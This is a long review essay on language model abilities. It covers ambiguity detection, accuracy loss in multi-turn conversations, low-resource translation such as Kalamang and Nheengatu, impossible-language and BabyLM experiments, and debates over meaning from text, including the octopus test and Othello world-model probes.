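Models from 2024 still tended not to notice ambiguity. *Correct-Detect* (2025) asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 whether sentences from a small part of the AmbiEnt benchmark were ambiguous, and they recognised at most 21% of the ambiguous ones. Reasoning seems to help somewhat. In *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025), which used 900 ambiguous Chinese sentences, freely available reasoning models did better than others at spotting and explaining the ambiguity. But when asked for the possible meanings, models often gave far-fetched ones.

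The newest evidence is less encouraging for the general-method version of the claim. "List the hotels and restaurants with parking" is ambiguous because "with parking" may describe both or only one of them. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) tested ambiguous database requests on Gemini 2.5 Pro and, in a later addition, on GPT-5.4 from March 2026 at three levels of reasoning effort. The researchers conclude that models need training aimed at ambiguity, and that greater size or longer thinking can't replace it. They had trained such a model themselves, so they had a stake in that conclusion, and other groups need to check it.

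### What a score means when people disagree

Nine people labelled each ambiguous AmbiEnt item with a single answer. Their agreement was 0.12, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. It rose to 0.67 when they labelled the reworded versions. If two people would match 40% of the time by chance, these figures would mean that they matched about 47% of the time on the ambiguous items and about 80% on the reworded ones. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what the sentence meant rather than about logic.

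Tests with one official answer per item can't show this. Suppose a test has 100 remarks, and people split 60/40 between two readings of 20 of them, with the majority reading as the official answer. A typical person who understands everything gets the 80 clear remarks right and agrees with the majority on 12 of the rest, for a score of 92. A model that also gets the clear remarks right scores 100 if it always picks the majority reading of the others and 80 if it always picks the minority reading, even though many sensible people would have given each of those answers. Differences between 80 and 100 therefore reflect how often the model agrees with the majority.

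Ruis and colleagues found that some of their participants' "errors" were alternative interpretations and others were mistakes in the answer key, so the average score of 86% doesn't measure how often people misunderstand each other. An earlier version of the task excluded exchanges that its makers found ambiguous. Excluding them makes the scores clearer, but it also removes the best tests of whether a model interprets people as other people do.

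This problem is severe for sarcasm, because only the person who made a remark can say for certain whether it was sarcastic. Song, Gao and colleagues (2025) review more than 200 papers in *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding*. They report a study in which GPT-4 roughly matched people at judging sentiment, emotional intensity and political positions, but did worse on sarcasm. They also write that language models have some ability to interpret idioms and metaphors, and warn that annotators often disagree about humour and emotion.

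The Conversation's article was therefore probably right about sarcasm when it was published, but too sweeping about idioms. GPT-4 dates from 2023, though, so its trouble with sarcasm is poor evidence about the models of 2026. Metaphor is still difficult in translation at least, as it was the most common label in the Last Translation Benchmark.

### Snowballs in five messages

All these tests give the model everything it needs at once, but people talking to a chatbot often start with a vague request and add the details later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference this makes, and ICLR (2026), a leading machine learning conference, named it an outstanding paper.

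Researchers split existing test items across several messages. In one item, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The opponent, the rate, the target and the melting follow in separate messages. A model that answers before the melting is mentioned will say three hours, and may then fail to revise that answer.

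A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. Laban and colleagues ran 15 models through 600 tasks, including programming, database queries, arithmetic and summaries, and repeated each task ten times. Performance fell by 39% on average when the task came in pieces, even though a conversation counted as a success if any of the model's answers was right. Models given all the pieces together as a list kept about 95% of their original performance, so splitting the tasks had not lost information.

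The researchers then split the fall into lower ability and higher unreliability. They measured ability as a model's score in its best runs on a task (the 90th percentile), and unreliability as the gap between that score and the score in its worst runs (the 10th percentile). Ability fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. For example, a hypothetical model that scores 95 in its best runs and 71 in its worst would drop to 80 and 29. The model can usually still do the task, but whether it succeeds in a given run depends much more on chance.

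Models did worse when a task came in pieces partly because they answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and built on their own wrong answers. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek R1, did no better than the rest. They wrote longer replies, which left more room for assumptions. Minimizing randomness in the text generation didn't solve the problem. Restating the task helped more. GPT-4o scored 59 when the task came in pieces, 77 when the user finished by repeating everything in one message, and 93 when it got the original task all at once.

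The simulated user was harder to deal with than real users in some ways and easier in others. Few people reveal the numbers in a sum one at a time, but real users also change their minds, and some never supply all the details.

### The same experiment in 2026

In July 2026, two of the same researchers tested newer models in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026). The simulated user held back two details, changed two, or switched twice from one task to a related one. On school mathematics, GPT-5.5 scored 99% when it got the whole problem at once, 96% with the late details, 97% with the changes, 87.5% with the switches and 80.5% with all three. In 2025, GPT-4o became unreliable as soon as a task came in two pieces, so late details in simple sums have become much less of a problem. On difficult internet-style searches, however, they still cut GPT-5.5's score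 from 65% to 46%.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, found much larger losses. They reused 414 of the 2025 tasks, revealed them piece by piece, and scored only the final answer. Across eight models, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 55.4%. The table gives the results for the four most recent commercial models, with the percentage right when the task came at once followed by the percentage when it came in pieces:

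| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Database queries | Commands to other software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95 → 65 | 97 → 88 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95 → 77 | 96 → 93 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97 → 73 | 99 → 99 | 99 → 42 | 98 → 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 → 56 | 98 → 95 | 93 → 36 | 94 → 38 |

None of these is its maker's strongest model, and Tack and colleagues delayed fewer details, which probably explains some of the difference in mathematics. Programming has clearly improved since 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 97% to 68% on such tasks. Developers have worked hard on programming assistants that handle long conversations, so this improvement looks more like a result of that work than a general gain.

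The database column looks suspicious because five of the eight models, which differ widely in ability, got either 45 or 46 of the 107 tasks right. If the models had only lost track of the conversation, their scores should have varied more. Some of the tasks may no longer lead to the expected answer after being cut up, in which case the average fall is overstated.

Chen and colleagues were mainly interested in suggestions that the user withdraws. For example, someone buying four bags for $300 considers taking two, then decides against it, so the right answer is still $300. Such suggestions lowered accuracy by a further eight points, but about half of that drop also occurred when the user merely asked two clarifying questions. The researchers think models treat whatever the user has mentioned as still in force. Some of their results don't fit this explanation. Claude Sonnet 5's programming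 score fell from 88% to 58% after the clarifying questions but only to 81% after a withdrawn suggestion.

Other tests show smaller drops. On *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75 on the first question to 59 on the follow-up. On *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on the first request to 68.6% on the third, but the automatic grader had no access to the evidence from earlier requests, so it may have marked down good answers. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) repeated the original comparison on 750 questions that require several facts. For some systems, much of the drop came from rewording the question as a set of clues, before any conversation began.

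### When to ask

A good assistant who lacked a detail would ask for it. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) compared ways of getting models to do this, using a simulated user with ambiguous questions. The last three columns give averages per conversation:

| Strategy | Right answers (%) | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
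| DisPO, which asks selectively | 64.7 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Asking for clarification | 59.8 | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 |

When models asked clarifying questions more often, they made about two thirds fewer wrong assumptions, but they repeated themselves, raised irrelevant points and got fewer answers right. Asking more often also lowered accuracy on ambiguous database requests, from 66% to 62%. This supports the complaint, made in defence of the models that failed the car wash question, that constant questions would drive people crazy.

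Whether a model should ask the user to clarify a request depends on how serious a mistake would be. If a question takes the user ten seconds to answer and a misunderstanding takes five minutes to fix, asking saves time on average whenever the chance of a misunderstanding is above one in 30. A model can follow that rule only if it notices that a request has more than one reading, an ability that models lacked when tested on AmbiEnt.

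Training can change models' habit of answering too soon. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models get lost because they misjudge what the user wants, rather than because they lack the ability to do the task. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) provide good evidence for this in *Found in Conversation*. They first trained five small models to wait or ask when information was missing, which made the models hold back too often. They then trained each model to answer a task split across several messages as it would have answered the complete task. On school mathematics, the models then reached 92% to 100% of the scores they had originally achieved with all the information in one message.

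The gap is therefore not a fixed limit of language models, and companies that sell chatbots have a strong reason to close it. But the researchers trained these models on mathematics problems split up in the same way as the test, and the models needed some further training to do well on database queries and software commands. The test also always supplied the missing detail eventually. A model that has learned to wait for such details could leave a real user without an answer if the user doesn't know that anything is missing.

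## Learning a language from little text

All these systems have trained on far more text than any person could read. Recordings made in homes suggest that children hear between two and seven million words a year, so a child in a talkative family has heard about 35 million by the age of five. Meta trained Llama 3, a group of freely available models from 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens (the chunks in which models receive text), or roughly 11 trillion words. That is over 300,000 times as many words as the child has heard.

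The ratio exaggerates the difference in how efficiently the two learn a language. Llama 3's text also covers chemistry, case law, programming and many foreign languages, none of which a five-year-old knows. The child also has help the model lacks, such as seeing the dog her mother is talking about. But the gap matters in practice because most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages are low-resource, meaning they have little or no text available for training.

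### A grammar of Kalamang

Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, has fewer than 200 speakers and is almost absent from the internet. The linguist Eline Visser published a 500-page grammar of it in 2022. A year later, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues used her book as the basis for a test, presented in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*. A model receives the grammar, a word list and some translated sentences (375, according to *Cartridges*, 2025), then has to translate new ones. The newsletter article *true zero shot mt* points out that Kalamang has no close relative with many speakers, so a model can't rely on vocabulary from a widely spoken related language.

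The benchmark uses chrF, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a reference translation. The best model of 2023 scored 45.8 when translating into Kalamang and 44.7 into English. A person who had studied the same materials scored 57.0 and 51.6.

Those models could take in only parts of the book at a time, but Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google announced in early 2024, could take in all of it. Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation* quotes Google's estimate that Gemini translated into Kalamang at "a similar level to a person learning from the same content". That estimate rests on a weak comparison. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) objects that the judge wasn't fluent in Kalamang and was also the learner whose translations were being compared with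 Gemini's.

Aycock and colleagues also asked what the model was learning from. Less than a fifth of the book's text consists of example sentences and word pairs with translations. In *bal se sor=at na*, "the dog ate the fish", the words in order mean dog, already, fish and eat, and *-at* marks the fish as the thing eaten. The rest of the book explains the grammar in prose. The researchers separated the two and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model. They scored it with chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words and pairs of words:

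| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples, word list and 400 extra sentences | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 extra sentences | 43.7 | 46.1 |

In translation into English, the book's example sentences alone did as well as the whole book. The whole book did 3.6 points better in translation into Kalamang, but Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary. Across all their prompts, including the whole book, the score rose almost linearly with the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt. A small translation program that they trained for an hour on the book's example sentences scored 34.2 into Kalamang, about the same as Gemini with the entire book.

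They conclude that they have "no evidence" that models can use grammatical explanations for translation, which is a weaker claim than saying that models can't. In the last two rows, the whole book still scores three points higher than the shorter prompt, even though a word list should have supplied most of the missing vocabulary. But this difference may come from the word-by-word notes on the examples, which the shorter prompt left out and which helped a great deal in another of their tests.

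### Rules without examples

Invented languages allow a cleaner test because the experimenter can supply rules without any example translations. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, wrote grammars in which each rule has two halves, one per language. For English and Japanese, one rule would pair "verb, then object" with "object, then verb", so that "open the box" becomes *hako wo akemasu*. The model had to produce the exact sentence the rules generate.

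GPT-5 translated almost perfectly with small grammars and short sentences. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached several thousand rules, about the size needed for a human language, and it did noticeably worse on sentences of more than 20 words. It had no trouble with changes in word order, but it did have trouble with less common scripts and with verb endings that only the target language had. Its typical mistakes were choosing the wrong word, making one up or leaving one untranslated.

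GPT-5 can therefore translate from rules alone, at least when they come as a tidy list, which is easier to apply than a linguist's prose. Many of its errors seem to come from failing to find a word in a long document rather than from misunderstanding grammar. Petty and colleagues also found that scores based on overlapping strings, like those used in the Kalamang experiments, made the translations look much better than they were.

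Developers can also train the skill of using such materials. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, gave a small Qwen model dictionary entries, similar sentences and, where available, passages of grammar for eleven languages. One copy learned to reproduce the correct translations. Another wrote its own translations after reasoning about the materials, and received a reward that depended on the chrF score. They then tested both copies on five languages left out of the training, including Kalamang:

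| Model | Varieties of Romansh used in training | Five new languages |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34 | 18 |
| Trained on correct translations | 60 | 9 |
| Trained by reward | 52 | 27 |

Training on correct translations improved the model on the languages in the training set but made it worse at new ones. Training with the reward improved both, which suggests that the model had learned something general about using a dictionary and examples. The general-method version of the claim depends on gains of this kind. But a score of 27 is very low, and because the reward and the test used the same measure, part of the gain may come from learning what scores well on that measure.

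### What it means to cover 1,600 languages

In March 2026, a team at Meta presented a family of translation models for more than 1,600 languages. The 2025 translation contest could hire annotators for Bhojpuri and Maasai, but nobody could do that for 1,600 languages. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, therefore estimated quality in three steps:

1. People rated translations from a limited set of languages on a five-point scale.
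2. The team fitted a curve that predicts these ratings from an automatic score.
3. They translated Bible passages from 1,560 languages into English, scored them automatically, and read the predicted rating off the curve.

An average score of 2.5 counts as "passable", which means roughly that most sentences keep their core meaning. The best of the new models reached that score for 440 languages, while Meta's earlier system, NLLB-200, reached it for 221. The old and new models all reached 3.5, which counts as "good", for about 130 languages. The project has doubled the number of languages that the models translate passably, but has not increased the number they translate well.

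Even 440 may be too high. Most models have probably trained on many copies of the English Bible, so a model that recognises a verse from a few names could recite it instead of translating. The automatic scores also miss some obvious errors. When one system translated the Swedish word for "cucumbers" as "tomatoes", the scores hardly fell.

Translating into these languages is harder. The older systems' output became little better than random after 300 to 400 languages, and the new models' after about 1,200. Alastruey and colleagues admit that no automatic score can tell whether the text in the remaining languages is grammatical or natural. The following table shows one of their models' chrF++ scores on a separate collection of text, which linguists created for this purpose and which doesn't come from the Bible:

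| Amount of training text for the language | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| High | 65.1 | 60.7 |
| Medium | 53.5 | 45.8 |
| Low | 38.7 | 30.8 |
| Very low | 27.6 | 18.8 |
| Zero | 21.6 | 12.6 |

The scores fall steadily as the amount of text decreases. Human raters also compared the new models with the strongest free competitor in 57 translation directions. The new models had a higher average rating in 44 of these, and their overall average was 3.38, against 2.67 for the competitor. For translation from widely used languages into smaller ones, the averages were 2.99 and 1.61. In three directions, including Spanish into the Mayan language Tzotzil, most translations from both systems got the lowest mark.

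Meta's models, which have between one and eight billion parameters, matched or beat a general-purpose Llama model with 70 billion. The team takes this as evidence that specialization may be more reliable than size. The result counts somewhat against the general-method version of the claim, but the team compared its models only with freely available ones, so the strongest commercial models might have done better.

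### The constitution in Nheengatu

Even a list of 1,600 languages leaves out more than three quarters of the world's total. Nheengatu, for example, isn't on Meta's list or in Google Translate. It was the common language of the Amazon for about two centuries until Portugal banned it in 1757. It now has between 6,000 and 10,000 speakers and has been an official language of the Brazilian municipality of São Gabriel da Cachoeira since 2002.

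In 2023 Brazil published its constitution in Nheengatu, after fifteen Indigenous translators had worked on it for two years. In *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu*, Carraro, Zevallos and colleagues (2026) matched this translation with the Portuguese text article by article, and added dictionaries, school books and transcribed conversation. They trained versions of NLLB-200 on the resulting 14,500 sentence pairs. From Portuguese into Nheengatu, their final systems scored about 64 on dictionary sentences, 45 to 48 on speech and only 32 or 33 on articles of the constitution held out of training.

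Longer training and larger models barely improved results on the constitutional text. Much of the remaining error involved legal terms, which the sources translate inconsistently. But when Carraro's team added 3,408 pairs, including just over a thousand snippets of conversation, the score on speech rose by 24 to 27 points, while scores on written text hardly changed. A benchmark of written sentences would not have shown the weakness on speech or the improvement.

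Nheengatu also has no agreed spelling. Words with more than one spelling make up 70% of the training text, even if accents are ignored, compared with 32% for Portuguese. The constitution has both *istadu-ita* and *istadu-itá* for "states". A program that scores translations by counting matching characters will give a correct translation a lower score if it uses the other spelling, and more computing power cannot settle which spelling the speakers should use.

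### Gaps between languages in other tasks

People want more than translation from a chatbot in their own language. The multilingual instruction task at WMT25 covered 30 languages and also asked models to reason, summarise and write. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports large differences between tasks and languages, and names reasoning, text generation and evaluation as the persistent hurdles.

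Some of the apparent gap in performance between languages comes from badly translated tests. For *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025), Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues had translators translate into Estonian the 1,767 test problems in WinoGrande, a collection of ambiguous sentences modelled on Winograd schemas. Models scored slightly lower on this version than on the English original, and notably lower on versions translated by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, in which up to 15% of the comparable problems had lost their original meaning.

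A bad translation can also make a problem too easy. One English sentence describes a girl who ate fewer beans than meat "because the _ made her full". In the Estonian machine translation, the verb is singular and "beans" is plural, so grammar alone reveals the answer. The human translators reworded the sentence to remove the clue. Elsewhere, they replaced a desert cactus with a juniper, which Estonians associate with their islands.

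French has plenty of text, but much less of it is from Quebec. Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues (2025), in *QFrBLiMP*, tested 77 freely available models on 1,761 minimal pairs, each consisting of a correct sentence and an incorrect one. A model passes if the correct sentence has the lower perplexity, which is

exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

for a sentence of n words. A perplexity of 50 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about each word as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely ones. Accuracy rose with the size of the model, but all the models failed on the types of pair that depend most on meaning.

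Sentences counted as correct if they followed the official guidance of a Quebec language agency, but native speakers don't always agree with that guidance. Twelve native speakers judged every pair. On average, 86% of their votes agreed with the majority, but only 70% did for sentences that end in a stranded preposition, as in "the girl I'm going out with". Some of the models' mistakes may therefore reflect how people actually write. The test also requires access to a model's probabilities, so it can't be run on the leading commercial models.

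### Possible and impossible languages

The amount of text language models need also matters to linguists, because it bears on whether the models can explain how people learn language. Noam Chomsky has long argued that children hear too little to work out a language from patterns alone and must be born with a specialised ability. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) summarises his opponents' view that children build up grammar with general abilities such as recognising patterns and sorting things into categories.

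Chomsky's best-known example is about forming questions. To turn "the man is happy" into a question, you move "is" to the front. A child could conclude that the rule is to move the first "is", but then "the man who is tall is happy" would become "Is the man who tall is happy?" Children hardly ever make this mistake. They treat "the man who is tall" as a unit and move the "is" that follows it.

In March 2023, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull applied the argument to ChatGPT in a *New York Times* essay. In Chomsky's theory, people can naturally acquire only languages whose rules work on units of this kind. A language that formed the negative by adding a word after the third word of every sentence would be impossible in this sense. They wrote that programs like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". If so, a model's command of English can't explain why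 human languages have the rules they do.

Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They altered about 100 million words of English in various ways and trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on each version. In some versions they shuffled the words of each sentence, at random or in a fixed pattern, and in others they reversed them. In the subtlest version, they moved the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural to four words after the verb. The models learned ordinary English best. Random shuffling was hardest to learn, while the rule that required counting four words made only a small difference.

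Part of the result for random shuffling is unavoidable. Six different words can appear in 720 orders, and even someone with perfect English couldn't predict which order a random shuffle will produce. That alone can multiply the perplexity of a six-word sentence by about three (the sixth root of 720). The fixed patterns don't have this problem, so the experiment still counts against "equal facility".

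Later work has weakened the result without settling the question. The linguist Tim Hunter objected that Kallini's team hadn't compared the counting rule with the kind of rule that matters to Chomsky, one that places the marker after a whole phrase. In their ordinary version, the marker was right next to the verb, which may simply be easier to learn. *Anything Goes?* (2025), by Xiulin Yang and colleagues, extended the experiment to twelve languages. GPT-2 mostly learned the real language more easily than its impossible versions, but its perplexity didn't separate word orders that occur in the world's languages from orders that don't. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also cites evidence that models and people often differ in their sensitivity to these two kinds of word order. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), by Imry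 Ziv and colleagues, tested more languages and more alterations, and found that GPT-2 usually learned the real and altered versions equally easily.

The outcome thus depends on which languages and alterations the researchers choose. All three groups trained GPT-2, a design from 2019. Chomsky and his co-authors were too confident, since some impossible languages are harder for models to learn. But the difference is weaker and less consistent than Chomsky's theory requires for people.

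### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from the amount of language a child hears. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear by the early teens, or on at most 10 million in a harder category. The tests are mostly grammatical minimal pairs and simple comprehension tasks.

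The winners of the first contest scored higher overall than a model trained on trillions of words. So a model doesn't need trillions of words to learn most of English grammar, although such a small model probably wouldn't know much law or chemistry. Unlike children, the best entries went through the same text hundreds of times. Presenting easy material first, as parents might, mostly didn't help. In 2024 the organisers also offered pictures with captions, but no entry in that category beat the organisers' own models. From 2025 they limited entrants to ten passes through the text, which makes the comparison with children fairer.

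BabyLM weakens the argument that children must have an inborn grammar because they hear so little language. It doesn't refute the argument, because a model can reach the right answers on minimal pairs in ways that a child's brain couldn't.

### Who needs to learn from little text

The version of the claim based on wide use hardly depends on whether models can learn a language from little text. Languages with abundant text have billions of speakers, and firms can make money from serving them alone. But the technology hasn't yet reached speakers of Kalamang or Tzotzil.

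The claim that AI progress is different this time because the methods are general holds up less well. The work needed to adapt SHRDLU and Watson to a new subject was a good test of how general they were, and adding a language to a translation system still takes a lot of work. The Nheengatu system needed fifteen translators, several dictionaries and a team to match up the texts and audit the sentence pairs. General models improve as they grow, but the best results for small languages still come from people collecting text for each one. A model that could learn from any grammar and dictionary would remove most of that work, and the experiments with invented languages and rewards are early steps towards one.

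For the human-level version of the claim, it is fair to compare a model with an adult who has a grammar book, not with a child, because the adult and the model both already know at least one language. Most employers would also be satisfied with a machine that needs trillions of words once but can then learn a new subject from a single manual. In 2023 the adult outscored the model by 7 points when translating into English and by 11 when translating into Kalamang. Employees constantly learn procedures that exist only in a manual and a few worked examples, so a model that makes poor use of explanations will struggle with much of their work, even if it writes English well.

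## Whether meaning can be learned from text alone

An adult who translates Kalamang from a grammar book already knows what dogs and fish are. A language model trained only on text has no experience of either, and some critics conclude that it can't learn what any word means, in Kalamang or in English, however much text it is trained on.

### The octopus test

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make the case with a story (NLU stands for natural language understanding):

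1. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands. They find telegraphs and chat through an underwater cable.
2. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns. In time it can predict how B will answer A, and it notices which words occur in similar contexts.
3. The octopus cuts the cable and replies in B's place. Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to fit the conversation.
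4. A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what rope or a coconut is, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say in similar exchanges. A may be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply.
5. A bear attacks A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't connect "bear" or "sticks" with anything on the island, so it has no useful answer.

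The bear exposes the octopus because a weapon has to work, whereas a pleasant remark about a catapult only has to sound right.

The argument behind the story depends on three definitions. Form is the part of language that people can observe, such as marks on a page or sounds. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve, and it concerns something outside language, such as getting a window opened. Meaning is the relation between the two:

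M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs, each joining an expression to a speaker's intent. For example, "Open the window!" is paired with the wish for an open window. Understanding an expression means getting from it to the intent. Training text contains only expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that a model can't learn the pairing, however much text it gets. They also gave GPT-2 a plea for help, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

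The argument has two famous predecessors. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rules in books. To people outside, the person seems to understand Chinese. In 1990 Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols become connected to the things they stand for. He pointed out that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, because every definition leads only to more Chinese words.

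In Searle's story, the man in the room answers perfectly, so no test of performance could reveal that he doesn't understand Chinese. Bender and Koller go further and predict that a system trained only on form will fail a sensitive enough test.

### How much the argument covers

Bender and Koller apply their conclusion only to systems trained purely to predict text. Their second example is an imagined model trained on all the Java programs on the code-sharing website GitHub. The training data includes only the code, not the results of running it, and the model is tested on what output a program produces. They admit that the test is unfair and say that this is their point, because the training data lacks the information the model needs.

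Colleagues replied that programmers also publish unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the expected outputs. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner might get part of the meaning from these, provided its developer equips it to recognise them. That concession matters because ordinary writing contains many similar pairs. In a novel, one character asks for the window to be opened, and the next sentence describes another character opening it. The description is still only text, but it records what the request was for.

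The argument also does not cover systems that learn from more than raw text, such as labelled examples. Most chatbots have had instruction training, in which people write or rate answers, and developers let programming models run code and reward them when it works. The argument as stated therefore applies to hardly any system now on sale, though it applies to the first and longest stage of these systems' training.

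The bear example is weaker than it was in 2020, because large language models have trained on advice from park rangers, while the octopus heard only two people chatting about their days. If such a model's advice to back away slowly saves A, her generous interpretation of the reply can't explain the success, since a random reply would not have saved her. Bender and Koller could answer that the rangers supplied the knowledge. A librarian who has never seen a bear would also rely on the rangers, but would already know what an animal is.

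### Stamps, accordions and gravity

Another reply, Piantadosi and Hill's *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), rejects Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill object that Bender and Koller assume, without showing it, that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists, and "perpetual motion machine" although such a machine could not exist. Even a familiar object like a postage stamp seems to have no essential physical feature. A stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online, and we would still recognise it as a stamp if someone paid for it to have a letter delivered.

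Piantadosi and Hill therefore favour conceptual role theory, in which a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts, in this case payment, letters and delivery. In physics, F = ma relates force, mass and acceleration, and most people who use it couldn't say what any of the three ultimately is. A model can learn relations of this kind from text. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, but people who don't know that water is H₂O also lack part of a concept, and "water" still means something to them.

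Text may reveal these relations because human concepts produced it, so a learner may be able to work backwards from the text to the concepts. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the motion of the moon, which gravity produced.

The theory has trouble with words like "left" and "right". A model can learn that they are opposites, that most people write with the right hand and that the heart is slightly to the left. But if somebody swapped the two words everywhere, every relation would still hold, and nothing in the text would show which side is which. Pointing once would settle it, so text may leave out only a little of their meaning. Piantadosi and Hill cite experiments in which language models needed only a few examples to connect words for colours and directions to the real things. They still accept that perception and action may lead to the richest understanding.

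The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two more replies. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that speakers needn't have encountered the things they refer to. We can talk about the Andromeda galaxy because we belong to a community in which the name has a history, and a model trained on that community's writing may inherit the reference too. Ellie Pavlick thinks the question is empirical, and that researchers should examine what models represent instead of relying on thought experiments alone.

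### A board inside a network

The best-known attempt to look inside a model used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on records of Othello games without telling it the rules or even that there was a board. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 or D6, so the "language" had 60 words, and the network had to predict the next square. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that opened with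 C5, a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on those games.

They then looked for the board with a probe, a small program trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. After each series of moves, the probe classified each square as empty, black or white. The best probe got about 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for a probe trained in the same way on an untrained network, so the probe wasn't simply working out the board by itself.

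That probe was fairly complex. A simpler, linear probe, which only adds up the internal numbers with different weights, did badly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that it had been looking for the wrong thing. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, and not whether the disc is black or white:

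| Method | Squares read correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing the most common state for that square and turn | 61.8 |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 75.0 |
| Complex probe for black, white or empty | 98.7 |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 99.6 |

A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues tested this with an intervention:

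1. They gave the network part of a game and picked a square, say one with a white disc.
2. They altered the network's internal numbers until the probe reported a black disc there. The list of moves stayed the same.
3. They let the network finish its calculation and compared its predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

The predictions fitted the altered board, whereas they would have fitted the original if the network did not use its record of the board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method worked equally well when the altered board was one that no legal game could produce, and that the network therefore could not have learned from past games. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result with a simpler change, adding a fixed set of numbers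 for "mine" or "yours".

This is strong evidence that training on sequences alone can produce an internal model of what underlies them. A later study, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), also supports that interpretation.

### What the critics answer

Critics draw part of their case from the same experiments. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computes the legal moves before it has finished computing the board state. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so the network may have learned a shortcut that it uses alongside its representation of the board.

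IBM's *How smart is machine intelligence?* describes a stricter test by Ashesh Rambachan's team. A network with a coherent model should accept the same continuations after any two series of moves that lead to the same position, and should distinguish between series that lead to different positions. A network can nearly always name a legal move and still fail this test. The team also trained networks on taxi routes in New York. These networks gave good directions, but the street map that the team reconstructed from their answers included roads that don't exist, and the directions got much worse when the route required detours.

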